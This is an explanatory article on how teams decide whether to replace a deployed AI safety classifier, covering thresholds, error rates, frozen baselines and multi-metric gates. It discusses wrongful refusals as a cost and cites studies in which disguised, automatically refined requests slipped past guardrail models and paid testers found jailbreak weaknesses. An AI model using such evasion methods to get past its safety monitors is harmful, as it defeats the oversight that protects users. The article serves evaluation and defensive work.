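# Promotion criteria for safety classifiers tested against fixed baseline models

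## What is decided when a safety classifier is promoted?

A safety classifier, also called a guardrail model or moderation model, is a model that sorts content into harmful and harmless. Companies run one beside a chatbot or other AI system to flag requests or answers that break a written policy. The surrounding software then blocks the flagged item, sends it to a human reviewer or logs it. Promotion is the decision whether to replace the classifier in service with a newly trained version. This decision is often difficult because the new version may be better on some measurements and worse on others, and every measurement has some error because it comes from a limited sample of test items.

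Few published studies address this decision directly. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, begins by noting that no common standard exists for evaluating these classifiers. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 request for comments from the US standards institute NIST, similarly describes consistent practices for AI testing in general as "only beginning to emerge". Much of the method for promotion therefore comes from clinical trials, medical-device regulation and machine-learning engineering. The fit is imperfect because people who want to get past a safety classifier adapt to it, unlike a blood sample in a medical test.

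### From score to block

A classifier can screen the user's request before the main model receives it, the model's answer before the user sees it, or both. According to the model card for Meta's widely used *Llama Guard 4 12B*, filtering requests catches dangerous ones early, while filtering answers gives the main model a chance to handle a dangerous request safely, so only unsafe answers are blocked. In some of Meta's internal tests, filtering requests reduced violations more than filtering answers did, but it also increased refusals more.

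The classifier may be several models in a chain. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content its larger one assesses, according to its *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a first stage that needs little compute passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage that needs more. For promotion, the whole chain counts as one classifier because users encounter only its final verdict.

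Many classifiers give each item a score, then flag the item if its score is above a threshold and pass it if the score is below. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for the company's free moderation service, includes an example with a frame from a war film. The service flags the frame for violence, which it scores at 0.86 out of 1, but not for graphic violence, which it scores at 0.38.

Raising a classifier's threshold stops fewer harmless items but lets more harmful ones through. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026), a study of a harm detector for models that take both images and text, uses a threshold of 0.4 to keep false refusals low and notes that a deployer can change it without retraining. The same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) can therefore behave like many different classifiers, so a proposal to promote a new model is incomplete unless it names a threshold.

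The team also has to choose the threshold before the test, using other data. If someone picks the value that scores best on the test items, the score on those items will overstate the classifier's performance. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) includes thresholds chosen this way, labels them exploratory and adds a separate evaluation on held-out data. For several comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues instead set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. This let them compare how well the classifiers resisted attack at the same refusal rate.

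### Recall, false positive rate and base rate

Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Together they make up the operating point, which changes whenever the threshold changes. The counts below are invented.

| Test items | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
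| Harmless | 100 | 49,900 | 50,000 |

Recall here is 1,800 / 2,000, or 90.0%. The false positive rate is 100 / 50,000, or 0.20%.

The base rate is the share of real traffic that is harmful. Readers can't work it out from this table, because the team decided how many harmful prompts to include. Recall and the false positive rate don't depend much on the base rate. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, give this as the reason why evaluators of medical tests favour the equivalent pair, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is recall, and specificity is the share of harmless items that the classifier does not flag. For a safety classifier, recall and the false positive rate stay largely independent of the base rate only as long as the kinds of harmful request stay similar.

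The share of flags that are correct does depend on the base rate. If one in 1,000 real requests is harmful, then out of a million requests the classifier in the table would flag 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones and about 2,000 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so roughly seven in ten flags would be wrong. ToxicChat, a public test set of real prompts to a chatbot demo, is about 7% toxic. At that base rate, with the same recall and false positive rate, 97% of the classifier's flags would be correct.

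### The gate and the frozen baseline

The candidate is the new classifier being considered for release, and the incumbent is the classifier now in service. A frozen baseline is an earlier or outside classifier that the team keeps unchanged for comparison. The incumbent is usually one of the frozen baselines. The gate is the written rule that turns the test results into a verdict of promote, reject or unresolved.

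Software engineers already automate simple promotion checks. TensorFlow's *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component* describes a Google tool that compares a new model with a baseline, such as the model now in use, and marks the new one as "blessed" if it meets criteria set by the developer. One example criterion is that the new model's AUC, a score that summarises performance across all thresholds, is no lower than the baseline's. According to a tutorial from TensorFlow (2021), the tool outputs a yes or no that later steps can use to release the model.

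That example criterion is weaker than it sounds when scores are noisy. A candidate equal to the baseline would come out lower about half the time by chance, and a slightly worse one would pass nearly as often as it failed. A gate therefore needs a third verdict, "unresolved", for results too uncertain to support either of the others.

Teams freeze baselines so that results are comparable over time and everyone has a known standard to beat. If one candidate beats the baseline by two points in March and another beats it by three in June, the two margins can be compared only if the baseline stayed the same. Feng and colleagues recall that makers of medical products have used frequent modifications to hamper competitors, who then had to compare themselves with "an ever-changing benchmark".

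Freezing a baseline requires more than keeping a copy of the weights. Feng and colleagues define a model as the entire pipeline that produces the output, including how data is prepared and how missing values are handled. In one of their examples, the US Food and Drug Administration requires the maker of a blood test to lock everything from blood collection to the algorithm. For a safety classifier, at least six things have to stay fixed.

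- **Weights.** A hosted service can change without any action by the team. OpenAI plans to upgrade its moderation model continuously, and warns that policies built on the scores "may need recalibration over time". The name that always points to the latest version is therefore no use as a frozen baseline. A dated version is a better choice, such as the one in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), provided that the service keeps offering it.
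- **Prompt.** Some classifiers take their policy as text at the moment of use, so a new wording makes a new classifier. Artificial Analysis wrote one broad policy for each classifier of this type, used it unchanged on three test sets and published the text.
- **Threshold.** Any change to it moves recall and the false positive rate together.
- **Output parser.** This is the code that converts generated text into a verdict. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* describes a parser that rejects content whenever the classifier's text contains the word "unsafe". Other classifiers answer "harmful" or "unharmful", and there a parser that merely searched for "harmful" would flag everything.
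- **Test items.** Artificial Analysis dropped rows without usable labels and ended up with 1,699 items from a set of about 1,725. Another team could drop different rows and still report a score under the same name.
- **Labels.** Policies change, and old labels then mark correct verdicts as wrong. When OpenAI tested its 2025 classifiers on a set from 2022, it had to adapt one policy to allow for later changes. Meta leaves competitors' models out of its comparison altogether because they follow different policies.

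If the team does find wrong labels, it can correct them, but it then has to score the candidate and every baseline again.

### Two ways to be wrong

A gate can promote a candidate that does not truly meet the criteria (a false promotion) or reject one that does. Feng and colleagues judge approval rules for medical software by how many bad modifications they approve and how often they approve beneficial ones. Both measures are needed because a gate could avoid all false promotions by rejecting every candidate.

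A false promotion harms different people depending on what got worse. If recall fell, it harms the people affected by the missed content, many of whom never used the product. If the false positive rate rose, more users with ordinary questions get refusals. Artificial Analysis argues that a single miss can be unacceptable in clinical tools or child safety, while a social platform can tolerate a few misses and loses more by frustrating legitimate users. The classifier can also get worse for only one group, such as speakers of a particular language, while its average performance improves.

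Wrongly rejecting a better classifier hurts the same people, because the harm it would have caught and the refusals it would have avoided both continue. This error is much harder to notice, since the candidate never acts on live traffic and no complaint or incident report can reveal the mistake. A shadow deployment, in which the candidate processes real traffic without acting on it, provides some of the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ran one for a month and found that their new system flagged 0.05% of traffic, though a flag rate alone doesn't show how many flags were right.

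### How sure can a test be?

A test set is a sample, and a different sample would have given a slightly different score. A 95% confidence interval gives a range around the score; if a team repeated the whole test many times with fresh samples, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. For a recall of 90.0% on 2,000 prompts, the range is about 88.7% to 91.3%. The significance level is the risk of a false alarm that the team accepts in advance. At 5%, a candidate that is no better than the baseline will be wrongly judged an improvement at most about 5% of the time. Power is the probability that a candidate good enough to promote passes the test. With a power of 80%, one such candidate in five fails. A stricter significance level reduces false promotions but, on the same test set, also reduces power. Teams usually improve both by adding test items.

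"Not statistically significant" is easy to misread as "no difference". Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that an earlier version of the company's classifiers had raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which was not significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is 19 more refusals in the sample, and would be 3,800 more in every million conversations. The sample was too small to settle whether an increase of that size was real. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues cited the same 0.38%, along with the computing overhead, as having limited the system's viability in deployment. Such gaps in reporting are apparently common, since NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* lists the failure to quantify uncertainty accurately among the weaknesses of common approaches to benchmark results.

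### Mixed results, and an invented case

Published comparisons show that a new classifier can improve on one measurement and get worse on another. On Meta's in-house test of answer filtering, Llama Guard 4's recall in English was 4 points higher than Llama Guard 3's, and its false positive rate was 3 points lower. Across seven other languages, its recall was 2 points lower, at 43%, though its false positive rate also fell by 1 point. Meta concludes that the new model "matches or exceeds" the old one's overall performance. A promotion gate has to define whether a 2-point loss counts as matching, and Meta's table has no confidence intervals to help judge that loss.

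Between the last two Anthropic systems that Cunningham and colleagues compare, computing overhead fell from 27.8% to 3.5% of an older system's, while refusals on production traffic rose from 0.036% to 0.050%. The rate at which paid testers found serious weaknesses fell from 0.0088 to 0.0051 per thousand attempts, but this is based on only six weaknesses, five in 569,000 attempts on the earlier system and one in 198,000 on the later one. At the earlier system's rate, testers would have found one or two in 198,000 attempts.

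This example is invented so that all the numbers can be shown. A company's incumbent classifier is the one in the table of counts above. The company's test set has 2,000 harmful prompts, 50,000 harmless requests and a separate set of 200 harmful prompts in languages other than English. The team fixed the candidate's threshold in advance and ran both classifiers on the same items.

| Measurement | Incumbent | Candidate | Difference in items |
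|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, 2,000 harmful prompts | 90.0% | 91.5% | 30 more caught |
| False positive rate, 50,000 harmless requests | 0.20% | 0.22% | 10 more wrongly flagged |
| Recall, 200 harmful prompts not in English | 88% | 86% | 4 more missed |

The company must decide whether to release the candidate. Its higher recall means that 170 harmful prompts get through, down from 200. If one real request in 1,000 is harmful, then in every million requests the candidate would catch about 15 more harmful ones and refuse about 200 more harmless ones. That may be worthwhile for a system that guards against weapons instructions but not for a homework helper. The loss outside English amounts to four prompts, which could be chance or the first sign that the candidate serves some users worse. With a slightly lower threshold, the incumbent might also match the candidate's recall at the same false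 positive rate, in which case the company would have no reason to replace it.

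## Which measurements belong in the decision?

A measurement belongs in the promotion decision if a bad enough result on it should stop the release even when every other result is good. The rest belong in the test report, where they help people understand the decision but can't change it. The team has to sort the measurements before the test, because anyone who already has twenty results can usually find a few on which the candidate beat the baseline. The division below is a judgement, based mostly on what each measurement caught or missed in recent evaluations.

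| Measurement | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, overall and in the gravest harm categories | Gate | An average can rise while a grave category gets worse |
| Recall on disguised requests | Gate | Attackers choose their own wording |
| Recall and false positive rate by language | Gate for the service's main languages, report for others | Small language groups barely affect the average |
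| False positive rate on ordinary traffic | Gate | It determines how many users get wrongful refusals |
| False positive rate on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects | Gate, with its own limit | Such prompts are rare in ordinary traffic |
| Latency and cost | Gate, as fixed limits | A verdict that comes too late can't block anything |
| Calibration | Report, unless people or software act on the scores | It can change without any verdict changing |
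| F1 and area under the curve | Report | Both can stay level while wrongful refusals multiply |

### F1 and the base rate

Many published comparisons lead with F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it lies closer to the lower one than an ordinary average would.

Suppose a team tests two classifiers on equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, and each catches 90% of the harmful ones.

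| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.2% |
| F1 on the balanced test set | 0.942 | 0.946 |
| Precision if 1 real request in 1,000 is harmful | 8% | 31% |
| Harmless requests flagged per million requests | 9,990 | 1,998 |

Classifier A blocks five times as many harmless users as classifier B, yet its F1 is only 0.004 lower. If A's recall rose to about 90.7%, its F1 would equal B's, and it would pass a gate that required only an equal F1. In a million real requests, that version of A would catch about 7 more harmful ones than B and refuse about 8,000 more harmless ones.

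A classifier's ratio of correct flags to wrong ones is b / (1 − b) × recall / false positive rate, where b is the base rate, the share of requests that are harmful. On a balanced test set, where half the items are harmful, the first factor is 1, but when one request in 1,000 is harmful it is 1/999. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), an analysis of tools that predict violent re-arrest, uses the same arithmetic. At a base rate of 1%, recall must be at least 99 times the false positive rate for at least half the flags to be right. For a safety classifier at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, recall must be at least 999 times the false positive rate, so with 90% recall the false positive rate can't exceed about 0.09%.

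A team could recompute F1 at the real base rate, which would give about 0.15 for A and 0.46 for B. Those scores separate the two, but the formula would still set how many wrongful refusals one extra catch is worth, and the company should decide that.

A promotion gate should use separate error rates for harmful and harmless prompts, because F1 also depends on how much of the test set is harmful. The main figure in the guardrail comparison by Artificial Analysis is an average F1 over three public test sets: WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest, a set of hand-written prompts in which harmless questions contain alarming words. The company made the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, whose classifiers are among those compared, and states that it carried out the analysis independently. The average weights the sets equally, so 450 prompts from XSTest count as much as 5,083 from ToxicChat. About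 7% of ToxicChat is harmful, compared with 44% of XSTest. With the same error rates, Classifier A would have an F1 of about 0.89 at ToxicChat's proportion and 0.94 at XSTest's. Artificial Analysis also charts recall and specificity separately, and *TRACE* (2026), a test set for models that write out their reasoning, reports both error rates beside F1.

### Recall by harm category

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 classifiers on more than 100,000 examples based on published safety policies from eight domains, such as finance, law and social media. The company Virtue AI employs two of the researchers and helped fund the study. The team had language models with weak safety training write harmful examples that broke specific rules, then produced harmless counterparts on the same topics. The results for two versions of Llama Guard show that an average can hide variation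 in performance.

| Source of the rules | Recall, Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Recall, Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 49.2% | 65.8% |
| Finance | 49.0% | 60.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 69.8% | 75.9% |
| EU AI Act | 38.7% | 3.8% |
| GDPR, the EU's privacy law | 24.5% | 3.4% |

A company that needed the two EU laws enforced would lose most of its protection by upgrading to Llama Guard 4. The model's low recall on those laws doesn't prove that it fails at its intended task, since Meta trained it on a different policy. Smaller reversals also occur in more familiar categories. On categories from Instagram's rules, the average F1 rose from 0.294 for the first Llama Guard to 0.605 for the fourth, but the score for hate speech fell from 0.777 to 0.734 between the third and the fourth.

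The team should take its categories from its own policy and put only a few in the promotion gate, such as child sexual exploitation or weapons. POLY-GUARD has more than 400 risk categories, and with that many, a good candidate would look worse than the baseline on some of them by chance. The other categories should go in the report, where a large drop can still prompt someone to investigate.

### Disguised requests and other languages

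Recall on plainly worded requests is a poor predictor of recall on disguised ones. Kang and colleagues took harmful examples that the five strongest classifiers had all flagged and added misleading text, such as a false claim that the list of risk categories had changed. They then used an automated process to refine the text based on the models' responses. On average, 19.8% of the altered examples got past WildGuard, a classifier from the Allen Institute for AI, and 92.8% got past the larger version of IBM's Granite Guardian. In the human resources domain, a team comparing only recall on unaltered examples would have picked Granite Guardian, which had the higher recall, even though 99.3% of the attacks on it succeeded, compared with 34.7% for WildGuard.

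If testers developed the attacks against the incumbent, the candidate gets an unfair advantage, because nobody has yet looked for its weaknesses. Testers should therefore put similar effort into developing attacks against each classifier and include both sets in the test.

A test of a classifier's performance across languages has to measure classification itself. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard report includes results in 14 languages, but it notes that the translated exam questions used don't directly assess classification. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model answered 85.3% correctly in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba. This gap is a good reason to suspect lower recall in Yoruba, but confirming it would require testing the model on harmful and harmless prompts in Yoruba.

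### Two false positive rates

Most ordinary traffic is easy to classify, so a classifier can have a very low false positive rate on it and still block many legitimate questions about drugs or violence. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as "how to kill a mosquito". WildGuard wrongly flagged 23% of them and Llama Guard 4 flagged 7%. On six other test sets that mixed harmful and harmless items, WildGuard had the second-highest average F1 of the 13 classifiers, at 84.8, and Llama Guard 4 had 75.8. Choosing between the two by F1 would have favored WildGuard, even though it flagged more than three times as many of the harmless PHTest prompts.

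The overall false positive rate would barely change if a classifier got much worse on difficult harmless prompts. If these prompts make up 0.5% of harmless traffic, a rise from 7% to 23% in their false positive rate adds only 0.08 percentage points to the overall rate. The promotion criteria therefore need a separate limit for them. It should be looser than the limit for ordinary traffic, because test writers deliberately choose prompts that are hard to classify.

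Precision on a test set cannot replace the false positive rate or the miss rate. Across the classifiers in POLY-GUARD, average precision on social media content was about 70% and average recall was 48%. Kang and colleagues conclude that the classifiers accept more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. But because the test set is balanced, those figures imply a false positive rate of around 20%. That would be far too high on ordinary traffic, though the rate there may be lower because many of the harmless test items are deliberately hard.

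### Comparing recall at a matched operating point

In the invented example above, some of the candidate's extra recall may come from its threshold alone. The team can find out by comparing both classifiers at the same false positive rate:

1. Collect harmless requests from ordinary traffic that appear in neither the training data nor the test set.
2. Choose a target false positive rate, say 0.2%.
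3. Set each classifier's threshold so that it flags 0.2% of these requests. With 50,000 requests and no tied scores, this is the 100th-highest score.
4. Keep the thresholds fixed, run both classifiers on the test set and compare their recall.

Someone has to check the top-scoring requests before step 3. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, 50,000 unchecked requests contain about 50 harmful ones, and these would take up much of the allowance of 100 flags.

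The false positive rate on the test set will differ a little from the target, so the team should report it next to recall. The team should calculate this rate by counting flags at the actual threshold. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) re-examines a public implementation that instead interpolated between neighbouring thresholds. For one simple text-similarity detector, interpolation gave a false positive rate of 50%, while direct counting gave 1.5% (23 out of 1,500).

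Comparing classifiers at their default thresholds can change which one scores higher. On ToxicChat, Lek and colleagues found that the 8B version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard was better than NVIDIA's NemoGuard at ranking harmful items above harmless ones (89.8 against 82.0 on a measure that covers all thresholds). But at the standard threshold of 0.5, Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 68.9, compared with 76.8 for NemoGuard.

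A matched comparison shows which classifier is better at telling harmful from harmless, but users will experience the change from the incumbent's present threshold to the candidate's proposed one. The false positive rate at the proposed threshold should therefore remain a promotion criterion. Suppose the incumbent, reset to the candidate's false positive rate of 0.22%, reaches 91.4% recall, against the candidate's 91.5%. The company could then get nearly all of the benefit of promotion by changing the incumbent's threshold. The incumbent at its new threshold should become another frozen baseline, because it is the easiest alternative to promotion.

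Some baselines return only a label. Kang and colleagues left out score-based measurements partly because services such as Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail don't provide explicit scores. Such a baseline has a single operating point, so the team measures its false positive rate on the separate harmless requests, sets the candidate's threshold to produce the same rate and compares recall. The result holds only at that rate. If the baseline flags 3% of harmless requests and the service can tolerate 0.2%, higher recall at 3% is of little use. If both classifiers return only labels, the team can't match their false positive rates, and the candidate is clearly better only if it improves either recall or the false positive rate without worsening the other.

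Even a classifier that gives scores may not have a usefully adjustable threshold. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) examined a classifier that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores were practically 0 or 1. When Na limited false positives to 1%, the classifier kept only about 10% of its recall. Na tested just one such classifier, as a rival to his own, so the result may not hold for others. Plotting a baseline's scores before planning a matched comparison is still worthwhile.

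### What area under the curve leaves out

Area under the curve (AUC) is the area under a graph of recall against false positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Computing it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it includes false positive rates from 0 to 100%. A service that can tolerate a rate of at most 0.5% uses only the leftmost 0.5% of the graph, which contributes at most 0.005 to the AUC. A classifier that catches nothing in that range could still have an AUC of 0.995, compared with 1 for a perfect classifier.

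Real results show the same problem. In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), a study of safety and hallucination detection, three configurations of a Qwen model were compared, and the one with the highest overall AUC caught the fewest harmful or false items at a false positive rate of 1%. The configurations had AUCs of 0.882, 0.879 and 0.879, and their recall at that rate was 24%, 36% and 33%, respectively.

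AUC also stays the same if every score rises by an equal amount, because the order of the scores doesn't change. But a fixed threshold then flags more harmless requests. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied small classifiers that read the internal activations of a main model. They replaced the main model with an updated one and kept the classifiers and thresholds fixed. In the worst of 18 cases, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18.

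### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts verdicts into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine classifiers on 12 public datasets and found most of them overconfident. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% on requests and 11.4% on answers. On disguised requests, WildGuard had a high F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%.

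Newer classifiers do somewhat better. Lek and colleagues measured an average error of 13.8% for Qwen3Guard and 8.75% for their own model. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that extra robustness training cut the error of Llama Guard models by 35–40%.

The promotion decision doesn't need to include calibration for a classifier that only blocks or passes requests. Temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one constant, can improve calibration without changing the order of the scores, and with a matching threshold every verdict stays the same. Na used it to reduce one classifier's calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5%. Calibration on a test set also doesn't carry over to traffic with a different base rate of harmful requests. If a score of 0.9 is right nine times in ten on a balanced set, it would be right less than once in 100 where one request in 1,000 is harmful.

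Calibration belongs in the promotion decision if the company uses the classifier's confidence scores to decide which cases go to a human reviewer. Na's classifier had an error rate of 17.2% across all cases, and 5.5% when it skipped the half in which it was least confident. An overconfident candidate would send reviewers the wrong cases. The training method in *UniGuard* (2026) penalises overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence because a human can still catch a mistake in a case that the classifier marks as doubtful.

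### Latency and cost

Latency and cost should be limits that the candidate must stay within, because being a few milliseconds faster than the incumbent doesn't justify more misses. Classifiers can differ greatly in speed. On the same type of graphics card, the reasoning classifier in Na's study took about 10 seconds per verdict, while Na's own took 0.07 seconds. A company that wants to check an answer sentence by sentence as it appears could use only the second. A slower model is acceptable when it can run in the background, as OpenAI's larger classifier sometimes does. The user continues in the meantime, and OpenAI intervenes if the classifier finds something unsafe.

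Published latency figures may not apply to a busy service. Artificial Analysis timed 450 prompts per classifier, one request at a time. It ran most classifiers on its own servers but reached OpenAI's over the internet. A team should time both classifiers on its own hardware under peak load, and set latency limits for the slowest requests as well as the average.

### What developers report

Developers' own reports rarely contain enough information to apply a gate like this. The gpt-oss-safeguard report gives "multi-policy accuracy", which counts an item as correct only if the model's verdict is right under every policy supplied. The larger open model scored 46.3% and OpenAI's internal classifier 52.2%. The test is demanding, since a model that is right 93% of the time on each of ten policies, with independent errors, would score only 48%. But it counts misses and false alarms as the same failure.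 The report's other classification results are F1 scores. On OpenAI's 2022 test set, the open model scored 82.9% and the internal one 82.8%, which OpenAI calls a statistically insignificant difference. Without recall and false positive rates, nobody outside the company can tell whether the two models make the same kinds of error.

Anthropic's recent system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, describe the trade-off more directly. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but says the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic accepted blocking some harmless use because the new model had stronger hacking abilities. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 announced a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while the company works to reduce false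 positives. The acceptable false positive rate evidently depends on what the main model could do if the classifier missed something, so a team may need to revise its limits even if the classifier hasn't changed.

A classifier's trigger rate differs from its false positive rate. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that the classifiers on Opus 5 trigger 85% less often than those on Fable, partly because Anthropic now permits source code analysis. A policy change like this lowers the number of flags even if the classifier is no better at telling harmful from harmless. To separate the effect of the policy from any improvement in the classifier, a team would have to relabel the test items under the new policy and rescore both classifiers.

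## How can several measurements give one verdict?

A team needs a rule for combining its measurements into one verdict, and two reasonable rules can lead to opposite verdicts on the same results. The invented candidate above improved overall recall but did slightly worse on harmless requests and on non-English harmful prompts. A company that requires an improvement on every measurement would reject it, while one that adds the results into a single score might release it.

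Clinical trials that measure several effects of a drug also have to reach one verdict. *Efficacy assessment in trials of complex and rare diseases*, a comparison of trial methods, sorts the tests by what the drug must do to pass. It may have to work on both outcome A and outcome B, on at least one of them, on the average of the two, or on A before B is considered. Most promotion rules use one of these requirements or a mixture of them.

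### Better on everything

The strictest rule is to release a candidate only if it beats the baseline on every measurement. Guo's lecture slides, *Analysis of Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, describe this as the most stringent goal a trial can have. The strongest argument for the rule is that nobody has to decide how many wrongful refusals one extra catch is worth, because a candidate that passes is no worse on any measurement.

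Good candidates rarely improve on every measurement at once. Suppose a candidate halves the misses and has exactly the same false positive rate as the incumbent. A superiority test on the false positive rate at the 5% level would pass it about one time in 20, so the gate would nearly always reject a very good classifier. Feng and colleagues also ask what should happen when a model is already almost perfect on one measurement. If the incumbent catches 199 of 200 child-safety prompts, a candidate can catch at most one more, and no test could distinguish that gain from luck.

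### A weighted score

A weighted score multiplies each result by its importance and adds them up. In the invented case, with about 15 extra catches and 200 extra refusals per million requests, the score favours the candidate if the company considers one extra catch worth more than about 13 wrongful refusals. If the company can say how many wrongful refusals a catch is worth, a weighted score is a very good choice because it allows sensible trades and needs only one statistical test.

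The difficult part of combining several measurements into one score is designing the score. In *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, a paper on how Spotify evaluates changes to its product, Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) note that this generally takes long research and strong agreement within the organisation. They add that people can struggle to understand their results when the score is a complicated mixture.

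A weighted score also lets a gain on one measurement offset a loss on another. Suppose overall recall gets 80% of the weight and recall outside English gets 20%. The candidate's 1.5-point overall gain contributes 1.2 points, so recall outside English could fall by almost 6 points and the score would still rise. People who write in those other languages would benefit little from the overall gain.

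I would be safer to use the score earlier, to choose which of several candidates goes to the gate.

*Including Quantitative Benefit‐Risk Assessment in Seamless Phase 2/3 Designs With Dose Selection* describes a trial design of this kind by Jaki and Hampson (2016). Researchers pick the dose with the best weighted sum of interim results, then test that dose on every outcome separately, with stricter cut-offs to allow for the selection. A classifier team can avoid the stricter cut-offs by selecting its candidate on data that it doesn't reuse in the gate.

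### Counting benchmarks won

Some developers count the benchmarks on which their classifier did better than the baseline. This avoids converting recall, F1 and false positive rates to a common unit, and a large majority across varied tests suggests a broad improvement. But the count treats one more correctly classified prompt the same as a gain of 50 points. A candidate exactly as good as the baseline would also do better on at least 11 of 18 independent benchmarks about 24% of the time by chance.

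The choice of benchmarks can matter even more. In the single-author preprint *Semalith v1.4*, Addagada (2026) claims 11 wins out of 18 against Llama-Guard-3-8B. Semalith is a small classifier for financial-services content, general harm and prompt injection (text meant to make an AI system ignore its instructions). It won all seven prompt-injection tests, six of them by 50 points or more, so luck doesn't explain those wins. But by Addagada's count, Llama Guard 3 won five of the six general-harm tests. On one of these, WildGuardMix, a set of mixed harmful and harmless conversations, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.754 and Semalith had 0.290.

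A company that moderates ordinary chat would do better with Llama Guard 3, whatever the total number of wins, and Addagada acknowledges that neither model dominates. The total also depends on how finely the benchmarks are divided, since three of Semalith's wins come from three levels of one benchmark, Mosscap. The preprint gives Semalith 11 wins, but its own table shows 12. Addagada excludes a copyright test, but that doesn't explain the difference, because Semalith lost that test and still has 12 wins out of 17 without it.

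### Absolute floors

A floor is a minimum that doesn't depend on any baseline, such as 85% recall on weapons requests. For false positives or latency, the limit is a maximum, or ceiling. Floors suit requirements that come from outside the comparison, such as a legal duty or the number of cases human reviewers can handle. They also prevent a weak baseline from setting a weak standard. For example, Llama Guard 4's recall of 43% across seven languages was close to its predecessor's, but a company could still reasonably find 43% unacceptable.

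Floors used alone allow the classifier to get worse. With a floor of 85% and an incumbent at 90%, a candidate at 86% would pass despite missing 80 more of 2,000 harmful prompts than the incumbent. A floor is also tied to one test set, since 85% may be easy to reach on plainly worded requests and impossible on disguised ones. The team should set each floor for a particular test set and also compare the candidate with the incumbent.

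### Tests in a fixed order

The team can instead rank its tests in advance and stop at the first failure. It might first test whether recall in the most serious categories has held up, then the false positive rate, then whether overall recall has improved. Each test can use the full 5% significance level. The chance of making any false claim is still at most 5%, because the team can make one only by passing the first test whose claim is untrue.

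One common sequence of tests needs only a single confidence interval. *Through the looking glass*, a guide to non-inferiority trials, explains that researchers can first check that the whole interval lies above the largest acceptable loss. If it also lies above zero, they can claim superiority with no statistical penalty. A safety team can do the same with the difference in recall between a new classifier and the baseline.

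The weakness of testing in a fixed order is that one failed test prevents the team from claiming gains on any later test. If the most serious category comes first and has only 200 test prompts, a noisy result there would stop the team from claiming a clear gain on the other 2,000. The order matters only if the gate can accept partial success, because when promotion requires every test to pass, the verdict is the same in any order.

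### No large loss, and at least one gain

The most useful rule for classifiers accepts small losses but requires a gain. A candidate passes if it is no worse than the baseline by more than a set margin on every measurement, and better on at least one. Perlman and Wu (2004), in *A Note on One-Sided Tests with Multiple Endpoints*, discuss a test that Bloch and colleagues proposed for this rule in 2001, for trials comparing two treatments. Feng and colleagues applied the rule to classifiers and called an update that satisfies it "acceptable". In symbols, a candidate is an acceptable replacement for a baseline if:

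- mₖ(candidate) ≥ mₖ(baseline) − εₖ for every measurement k, and
- mₖ(candidate) > mₖ(baseline) for at least one k.

mₖ is the true value of measurement k. Higher values are better, so specificity replaces the false positive rate. The margin εₖ is the largest loss the company will accept on that measurement. If every margin is zero, the rule requires a gain on at least one measurement and no loss on any of them.

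With wider margins, changing only the threshold can satisfy the rule. Suppose the incumbent has 90.0% recall and a 0.20% false positive rate, and lowering its threshold changes these to 91.4% and 0.22%. With margins of 2 points on recall and 0.05 points on the false positive rate, lowering the threshold is acceptable because recall rises, and so is restoring it afterward because the false positive rate falls. A company could keep alternating between the two settings, satisfying the rule each time, without making the classifier any better at detection.

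Feng and colleagues suggest choosing margins that favour a better trade-off between the two error rates. A safety team can address the problem more directly by requiring the gain in recall when the candidate and baseline are matched on false positive rate, while still applying the margins at the candidate's proposed threshold.

### The chance of a false pass

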